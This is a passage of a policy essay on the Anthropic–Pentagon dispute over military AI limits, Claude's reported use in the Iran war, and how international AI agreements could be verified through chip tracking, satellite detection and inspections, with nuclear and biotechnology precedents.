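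The Washington judges deferred more to the government. When they declined to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI in wartime. In September the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

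Outside opinion is also divided. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer also argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty caused when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. By contrast, Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that 17 former officials from both parties asked the full appeals court to reconsider its decision, warning that it would "threaten all defense contractors".

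The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put its two limits back into military contracts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. The courts are deciding whether it can also punish a company for refusing, which affects how much the next company to refuse stands to lose.

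### What rival companies and their staff did

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI set three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It would also run its models only in the cloud, which makes it harder to build them into a weapon that must work without a connection. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected, so the limits add protection only to the extent that they go beyond existing law. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

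A few days later, on March 2, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance in its Pentagon contract. The wording prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. That covers part of what had worried Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal and the publicity around it may have helped persuade the Pentagon to accept the new wording.

More than 875 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to the security company Malwarebytes (2026). They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. Some also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that leaders at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns and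 might fear a repeat of the Maven revolt.

This time the protests did not stop Google, which now supplies AI for secret military networks eight years after leaving Maven. In May the Pentagon made deals for its classified networks with seven companies and left out Anthropic, DW reported. The Pentagon now lists eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All have agreed to "lawful operational use".

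### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

In February a Pentagon official conceded to Axios that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Replacing Claude was slow for other reasons too. According to Scientific American, the military has to remove each connection separately, put any new model through security reviews, and teach operators how it fails, because each model fails differently. In March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from Anthropic's products in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

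By September 10, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". He told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was a party to the dispute, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence of their quality. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said in October that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

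However, several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a report for Taiwan's Newtalk. Both accounts could be true if Maven had switched but some other systems had not. The Pentagon confirmed to the BBC that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. Going by the latest of these dates, the change took about seven months.

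Anthropic therefore kept Claude out of future military work, as Google had done with its software in 2018, but another developer supplied similar technology within months. Anthropic also avoided government capture, because the Pentagon never carried out its threat to compel supply and the company could withdraw and keep its technology. Michael called the Pentagon's dependence on one model a mistake, and it now has several suppliers, so the next developer to refuse may have less influence.

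Mythos is a partial exception, because a developer with a capability nobody else can match is harder to exclude, at least until rivals catch up. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. The administration was also divided over the ban. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was standing by the ban after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

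### AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. American forces kept using Claude, which was part of their Maven Smart System. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, says Maven gave them targets in real time and ranked the targets by priority. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) also cites CBS News on the use of Claude after the ban. This use did not break Trump's order, which gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Nor did it necessarily break Anthropic's terms, which allowed Claude to help people choose targets.

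Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds. The figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many people could have worked at once and officers may have prepared some of the list before the war. But it explains why critics doubt that human approval was always meaningful.

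One American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek and other outlets cite US officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both could be partly right, since a program can work as designed and still recommend a bad target if its data are old. People may also check less carefully when a computer has already ranked the options.

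The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, so nobody outside the government can say whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether an officer questioned the proposal, whether better software would have caught the error, or whether Claude played any role. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in this one, The Next Web reported. His answer is plausible because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it has no way to find out whether its model was involved unless the Pentagon tells it.

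If the press reports are right, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike, because a person approved it. A developer that wanted to reduce the risk of such errors would have to set conditions on ordinary targeting, such as how recent the data must be or how long a reviewer must spend on each target. No leading developer is known to have asked for such conditions. The military would resist them even more strongly than it resisted Anthropic's limits, because they would involve the supplier in everyday operations.

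### Can Chinese developers refuse?

No leading Chinese developer is known to have refused the Chinese army, but the licence for DeepSeek's early models, including the original V3, prohibited military use "in any way". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence without such restrictions. Developers around the world use that licence, so the change is not evidence of pressure from the army.

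Reuters later found DeepSeek's models named in Chinese military purchasing documents and reported that the state arms maker Norinco had used them in a military vehicle. A US official accused DeepSeek of willingly helping China's armed forces. The documents alone don't show whether it did, because the armed forces could use an open-weight model without asking its developer.

In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms banned military use. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used, though it can still refuse to provide support or custom versions.

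A case from robotics suggests that a Chinese company can at least make a public promise. In October 2022 Unitree, which makes robot dogs, joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. In May 2024 the Chinese army displayed robot dogs carrying rifles at an exercise in Cambodia, and they looked like Unitree's. The company has denied selling to the military. If that is true, the army bought the robots elsewhere and added the guns, so the pledge limited Unitree's own conduct without preventing others from arming its robots.

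### Would a common line have changed the outcome?

If OpenAI, Google and xAI had joined Anthropic in refusing the two disputed uses, the Pentagon would have had no comparable model to switch to just as a war was starting. It would also have given up little by accepting the limits if, as it said, it did not intend those uses. OpenAI's three limits covered the same subjects, so the companies already agreed on much of what to restrict. They disagreed on whether to accept a contract that left other lawful uses up to the government.

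Without coordination, the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If each of four developers independently had an 80% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 41% of the time. The employees' letter was an attempt at coordination. As in a stag hunt, each company may be willing to refuse if it expects the others to, but gives in if it expects a rival to take the contract.

Even so, four refusals might not have kept AI out of autonomous weapons or surveillance for good. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals calling small AI companies after the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon could also have adapted an open-weight model. These options would have been worse at first, but an autonomous weapon may not need the best language model, and a surveillance program can partly make up for a weaker model by processing more data.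 A joint refusal might therefore only have delayed these uses by months or led to better terms.

A refusal by every leading developer might also have provoked the government takeover it was meant to avoid. The Defense Production Act requires scarcity, which is hard to argue while some developers are willing to sell. If all of them refused, the president could say that the companies had created a shortage.

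Antitrust law is another obstacle. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were competitors boycotting a government customer, and their political aims did not exempt them from antitrust law. Developers could argue that they wanted limits on use rather than more money, and that the Court protected a civil rights boycott in 1982. But they would still be taking a serious legal risk if they jointly refused to sell. Companies that each adopted the same public rule without an agreement would be safer, although regulators might suspect a secret agreement.

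The democratic objection is stronger against a joint refusal by all the leading developers than against Anthropic alone, because the government would have no other leading developer to buy from. If a few executives could block autonomous weapons, they could also block a use that most voters support, or demand something in return for giving way. Hegseth exaggerated when he accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations, since he had other suppliers, but the phrase would fairly describe what a joint refusal would give the companies.

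Defenders of a common line can argue that declining to sell is not governing, because the state would keep its courts, its police and the power to build its own models, and Congress could pass a law requiring companies to supply what they had refused. They can add that companies in a democracy may refuse work they think will kill people by mistake, and that their engineers know better than most officials how a model fails. This is a good defense when companies refuse because the technology is unreliable. It is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly because the law was out of date, since changing the law is the legislature's job.

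Developers could reduce the conflict by making their joint refusal temporary. They could refuse to support autonomous weapons until a model passed published reliability tests, and refuse to support mass surveillance until Congress voted on whether to allow it. Elected representatives would then make the final decision, and a company that kept refusing after such a vote would be much harder to defend. But Congress might take years to vote, and until then the companies' refusal would amount to a veto.

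## Can anyone check that a rival keeps an agreement?

Anthropic had no way to see whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits in its contract. Two governments that agreed to limit advanced AI would have the same problem with each other. Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it.

Much of the disagreement about cooperation comes from different views of verification. Many people who want to win the race assume that China would cheat and that nobody would notice in time. Amodei's plan for pacing eventually requires proof that China has slowed down too. A halt requires a way to detect secret training anywhere in the world, and members of a shared project need to know that none of them is building a separate system of its own. Even deterrence by sabotage works only if a state can see how much progress its rival has made. Wagman considers perfect verification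 impossible and argues that cheating only has to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that it isn't worthwhile.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Suppose a country gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out. If its rival finds out in time, the country gets none of that gain and loses L. With a chance p of detection, the expected result of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Keeping the agreement pays when that is below zero, which means

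p > G/(G + L).

In the low-danger version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, each country gets a payoff of 6 if both hold back and 5 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 7. A country that cheats on an agreement to hold back therefore gains 1 if it goes undetected. If its rival detects the cheating and races too, the cheater ends up 1 worse off than if both had held back.

| Situation | Gain from cheating | Loss on detection | Chance of detection must exceed |
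|---|---|---|---|
| The rival responds by racing | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The rival also imposes sanctions that cost 2 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| The same, but cheating could bring lasting dominance | 9 | 3 | 75% |

Fairly weak checks can support an agreement when there is little to gain by breaking it, but a much stronger deterrent is needed when a government expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world.

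Late detection deters cheating much less. If the rival finds out only after the cheater has secured its gain, the condition becomes p > G/L. The first row then requires a 100% chance of detection, and in the third row even certain detection would not deter cheating.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to monitor large-scale AI work. If each had a 20% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so about 74% of the time. That figure assumes the checks are fully independent, but real ones are less so because one good cover story may fool inspectors, satellite analysts and the project's own staff.

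### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest thing to track. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and three firms supply the special memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

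Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

No international register of AI chips exists yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use, and thinks a register needs engineering work but no new science. Investigators can already use customs data to find smuggling routes, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) suggests adding financial intelligence. A register would show who holds a chip but not what the chip is doing. It would also depend on China letting foreign monitors into its growing chip industry.

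Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. A developer could break the draft treaty's main training limit by running just 100 H100s for about four months.

A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within four milliseconds proves the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But today's chips would need new software, which an owner who wanted to hide something could decline to install.

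### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites are already used to look for data centres, which requires no one's permission. How much they reveal depends on the size of the site. The times below assume the draft treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach the limit | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Large buildings, power lines and a great deal of heat |
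| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | 28 hours | Cooling equipment far too big for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether a computer program could find data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that data centres can be reliably detected down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They note that this rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the test did not include data centres that anyone was trying to hide, and they could not rule out that a state could conceal sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

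Electricity records could also help inspectors find a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, and foreign inspectors would have to get the records from the country they suspected. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. Electricity records can't reveal a site of 100 chips, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

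The draft treaty's limit is thus so low that sites nobody can see from outside could break it. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach that, so inspectors could concentrate on large sites. However, these proposals would let everyone legally train models with a thousand times as much computing as the draft treaty does.

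### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. Rules in several countries already require developers to report on their models, but the United Nations brief warns that such reports do not replace outside checks.

Inspectors can test a report of a training run by repeating part of the run. During training, the operator saves snapshots of the model, along with a coded fingerprint of each so that it cannot alter them unnoticed later. Inspectors choose stretches of training at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 5% of the stretches were falsely reported, checking 60 would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time.

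Such a check can confirm the work that an operator has declared, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, Baker and colleagues propose three kinds of monitor:

- Security features built into the chips could keep a log of their activity. They would reveal the most, but each country would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and owners might have to replace older chips.
- Recorders on the network cables could capture the data that passes between chips. Inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres.
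- Power meters and other sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity. A cheat might disguise forbidden work to use the expected amount of power.

Some of the components exist, but no system is ready to verify compliance with a treaty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a network recorder. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade both built-in and external monitors until much more research is done. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Scher and colleagues hope to shorten the rollout to a year or two by modifying existing chips.

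Software can already recognise AI training from its pattern of power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests where operators were not trying to disguise their activity. Even with honest operators, a 5% error rate would produce 50 false alarms among 1,000 data centres, but the draft treaty allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country.

Human inspectors need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technical methods that do not work yet. Governments already station inspectors in some private businesses, such as American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless a federal inspector is present. The draft treaty would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in declared data centres, and a country would have 24 hours to open a suspected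 site after the council approved a visit. Staff could not move a large data centre in that time, but they could delete a model.

If all these methods left too much doubt, inspectors could have the chips switched off and make sure they stayed off. This is by far the most reliable check, but the owners would lose all legitimate use of the chips.

### Spies and whistle-blowers

People can reveal what instruments miss, including undeclared sites. Intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects, and a whistle-blower scheme would be simple to set up. The draft treaty would offer whistle-blowers asylum and cancel any contract that required them to keep violations secret.

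The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a secret project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure, and one with 20 staff has an 18% chance. A state would choose loyal people and threaten them, so the real figures could be lower. If AI did more of the research, a secret project could also employ fewer people.

Interviews with researchers could expose inconsistencies in a government's account, although the draft treaty would let that government have an official in the room. A state might also learn of a violation from a spy, but it may be unable to prove the violation to others without revealing the spy.

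### What could defeat the checks

Developers may not need large data centres forever. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier models. If it can, a thousand sites with 16 H100s each could work as one cluster of 16,000. Linking them would break the draft treaty, but no single site would be large enough to need registration or attract attention. The developer would still have to obtain all 16,000 chips, however, so a complete register of chips would make such a project difficult.

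Better training methods would also make a forbidden project easier to hide. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. Satellites can spot the larger project, but the smaller one would be practically invisible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold by itself. The draft treaty's limits on research are meant to prevent such advances, but research is even harder to monitor than computing.

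Checks could also miss the adaptation of a released model, which usually takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. A developer could train a large model illegally, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays within the limit. Inspectors who saw only the smaller model's training would find nothing wrong.

Inspections could also give away secrets. A visitor who can examine a model's code and parameters might steal them, and the computing cluster next door might belong to an intelligence agency. The draft treaty would bar inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training site. Baker and his co-authors want equipment that analyses the data confidentially and reports only whether the operator kept the rules. Ansari doubts that technology can entirely remove the conflict between privacy and verification, since more privacy generally means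 weaker verification. He also expects countries that import chips to object to remote off-switches, which would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else's computers.

Secret state projects combine most of these problems. A government can keep visitors out of a site, give it a private power supply and punish anyone who talks. It could even run a convincing domestic inspection system that leaves out its own laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly hopeful about chip tracking, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which leaves open whether either would believe the other's chip register.

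### Why military use is harder to check

Agreements on military AI mostly restrict how armies use a model. Use is harder to observe than training, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while a trained model may need only a few chips in a vehicle. The same model can also switch from summarising medical records to ranking targets without any change to the hardware.

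In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither country has an obvious way to tell whether the other's officers have thought about a strike or merely approved a computer's suggestion. Each army could keep records of human approval, but it could also forge them.

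Weapons inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside but that inspectors could tell apart by their neutron radiation. No comparable instrument can distinguish a drone that waits for human permission from one that does not. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change as soon as the inspectors left.

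Tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips might eventually help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) suggests that such a device could prove that a civilian model runs only in known civilian data centres. More speculatively, the device could also report what limits an army had programmed into a drone. But inspectors would have to confirm that it was connected to the system that actually controlled the drone, which the paper calls a difficult problem.

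Even perfect monitoring of military sites would leave civilian computers available for military work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think many states would trust their intelligence agencies to find the important military facilities. But some dangerous uses may not need a recognisable facility. To rule those out, inspectors would have to monitor civilian computing in general, which would be far more intrusive than any ordinary arms control agreement.

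A limit on training could restrain armies more reliably than a rule about use, because an army can't use a model that was never trained. For models that already exist, a country's own legislature and courts are better placed than a foreign inspector to find out how the army is using them.

### The optimists and the pessimists

In his 2010 article *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis argued that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. AI researchers then mostly used ordinary computers, so an inspector would have had little to count. Frontier models now need huge data centres and specialised chips, which makes his pessimism look outdated for large training runs. But he was writing about weapons, and for military use he still seems largely right.

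Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They observe that verification has tended to succeed when the forbidden activity was easy to distinguish from civilian work and played little part in the economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This would be plausible for a secret government laboratory that built nothing else. But today's frontier developers train their most dangerous models in commercial data centres and sell access to those models, so inspectors would have to find the forbidden project inside one of the world's biggest industries.

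A more recent pessimist, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, describes AI as just a form of distributed computing. He argues that governments could control it only by controlling computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. For now, this overstates the difficulty, because ordinary computers are a poor substitute for thousands of AI chips. His argument would become much more convincing if developers learned to train frontier models on small, scattered clusters.

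The optimists' case depends on concentrated chip production and large, visible sites, and neither is certain to last. Ansari warns that chip-making may no longer be concentrated by the time the most useful monitoring technology is ready. An agreement to restrain a few very large training projects could probably rely on existing methods, if both countries admitted inspectors. A halt with limits as low as the draft treaty's would need checks that nobody has yet shown to work against a determined state.

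### Tests that could settle the question

Baker and colleagues call for pilot schemes and teams of experts who try to fool the monitoring equipment. For example, a company could install network recorders and power meters in one of its data centres and pay outside specialists to try to hide a forbidden training run there. If the specialists kept succeeding after each round of repairs, optimists about verification would have to rely on inspectors and shutdowns.

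Friendly governments could run a similar contest for hidden sites. One government would hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips among ordinary buildings, and another would search for them using satellites, sales records and electricity data. If the searchers found all ten sites of a given size, they could be 95% confident that their true detection rate for that size was above about 74%, which would almost meet the strictest requirement in the earlier table. The contest should also count false accusations, since these could wreck an agreement just as missed violations could.

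The United States could test chip tracking without waiting for China, by comparing American sales records with the chips that inspectors find in American data centres. If many chips were unaccounted for, the same method would probably not work in China.

The hardest thing to test is whether the US and China would accept each other's inspectors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* takes as one model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. An AI version could start with one ordinary commercial data centre in each country, where neither side would risk much. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. Chinese and Western scholars have already written a joint paper, *US-China Verification of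 Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how far such cooperation could go.

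## Have states ever held back a powerful weapon?

Inspections are useful only if someone has agreed to a limit. Nuclear physicists discussed limiting their own work before any government took much interest in it, and their experience is the closest historical parallel to AI developers agreeing on limits among themselves.

### Scientists who tried to hold back

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that researchers share dangerous results on nuclear energy only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. The question became urgent in January 1939, when Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms could split. If each atom released enough neutrons to split others, the chain reaction might power a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear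 physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep such work secret.

Szilard still came close to getting an agreement. By early April, Fermi's group had delayed its papers, a Washington laboratory had promised to withhold future ones, and leading British physicists had offered support. Only Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. On April 22 it published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

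Joliot had several reasons to refuse. He disliked secrecy, and a team that published second might lose credit and funding. He found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented promise, especially one promoted by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Fermi's letter to him, written two days after Szilard's first, did not mention secrecy. A news report had also wrongly suggested that Americans had published the key result. AI companies that want to slow down face much the same doubts about their rivals, and the physicists had only a few laboratories to persuade.

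The second attempt succeeded because of the war. In June 1940, with France collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American researchers published on the subject. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong, turned to a much scarcer material and never obtained enough of it.

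American scientists stopped publishing on fission to keep their work secret from an enemy, which is much easier to agree on than not building a weapon. They went on to build the bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, took this as a sign of secret work, and warned Stalin.

By 1945 the bomb's builders had little say over its use. In June, a committee of Chicago scientists chaired by James Franck sent the Secretary of War the Franck Report (1945). They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, because a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust an American offer of arms control. They added that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay revealing the weapon to keep its head start. On June 21, officials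 decided there was no alternative to using the bomb. Scientists were divided too, as the officials' scientific advisers, including Fermi, had been unable to suggest a demonstration likely to end the war.

Franck's committee worked for a government project that owned everything it made. Today's AI developers own their models and can refuse a contract, as Anthropic did, so they have more influence than the physicists had. They would lose most of that influence if the government took them over.

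After the war, scientists tried to influence governments from outside. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. British Pugwash (2025) credits a 1962 meeting with the "black box", a sealed set of instruments that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* reported that a joint American and Soviet proposal on seismic monitoring helped the test ban talks. But the 1963 treaty did not need the boxes because it left underground tests legal. Pugwash's clearest contribution was probably to keep experts talking when their governments were hostile. Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and later led Pugwash, said its members often waited years to see any effect.

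Biologists had quicker success. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, which they feared might create dangerous microbes. Laboratories appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government adopted similar rules in 1976 for research it funded.

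The pause delayed research by only about seven months, and public funders could later enforce the rules by withholding grants. Almost nobody was selling gene-spliced products yet, and Herbert Boyer, one of Berg's co-signatories, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. A similar pause in AI would interrupt an industry worth trillions of dollars. The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a programme to use the new techniques for weapons.

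### The attempt to put the atom under international control

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, advised by David Lilienthal, Robert Oppenheimer and others, drew up a plan in March. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied five days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the proposals.

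| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March | Baruch, June 14 | Gromyko, June 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A UN authority would own all uranium production and do all the dangerous work | The authority would do the dangerous work, but companies could mine and refine uranium | Governments would ban the bomb, with a committee under the Security Council to oversee them |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
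| Violations | No penalties specified | Swift punishment that no country could veto | Punished under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, it went no further.

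Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials wanted to keep American bombs to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

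The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was another obstacle. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that Moscow's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. This was a real concern because several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

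A shared AI project would raise the same question of who gives up what first. But the United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe think equal power would have made a balanced bargain easier to find then. The history also shows that a plan as radical as MAGIC, the AI monopoly proposed in 2023, can become official policy, at least after a shock as great as Hiroshima.

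### What the treaties achieved

Later agreements asked for less and achieved more.

| Agreement and year of signing | Result | What it did not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space | Underground tests, and atmospheric tests by France until 1974 and China until 1980 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared by the 1970s | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 |
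| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Countries banned a whole class of weapon for the first time | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States and Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 | A new Russian missile that, according to Washington, broke the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Members destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles by July 2023 | Syria's use of chemical weapons |

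The treaties were only part of the reason for this restraint. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection instead, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China over AI. States can also hold back without a binding treaty. A treaty banning all nuclear tests was signed in 1996 and has never taken effect, yet only North Korea tested nuclear weapons from 1999 to 2025.

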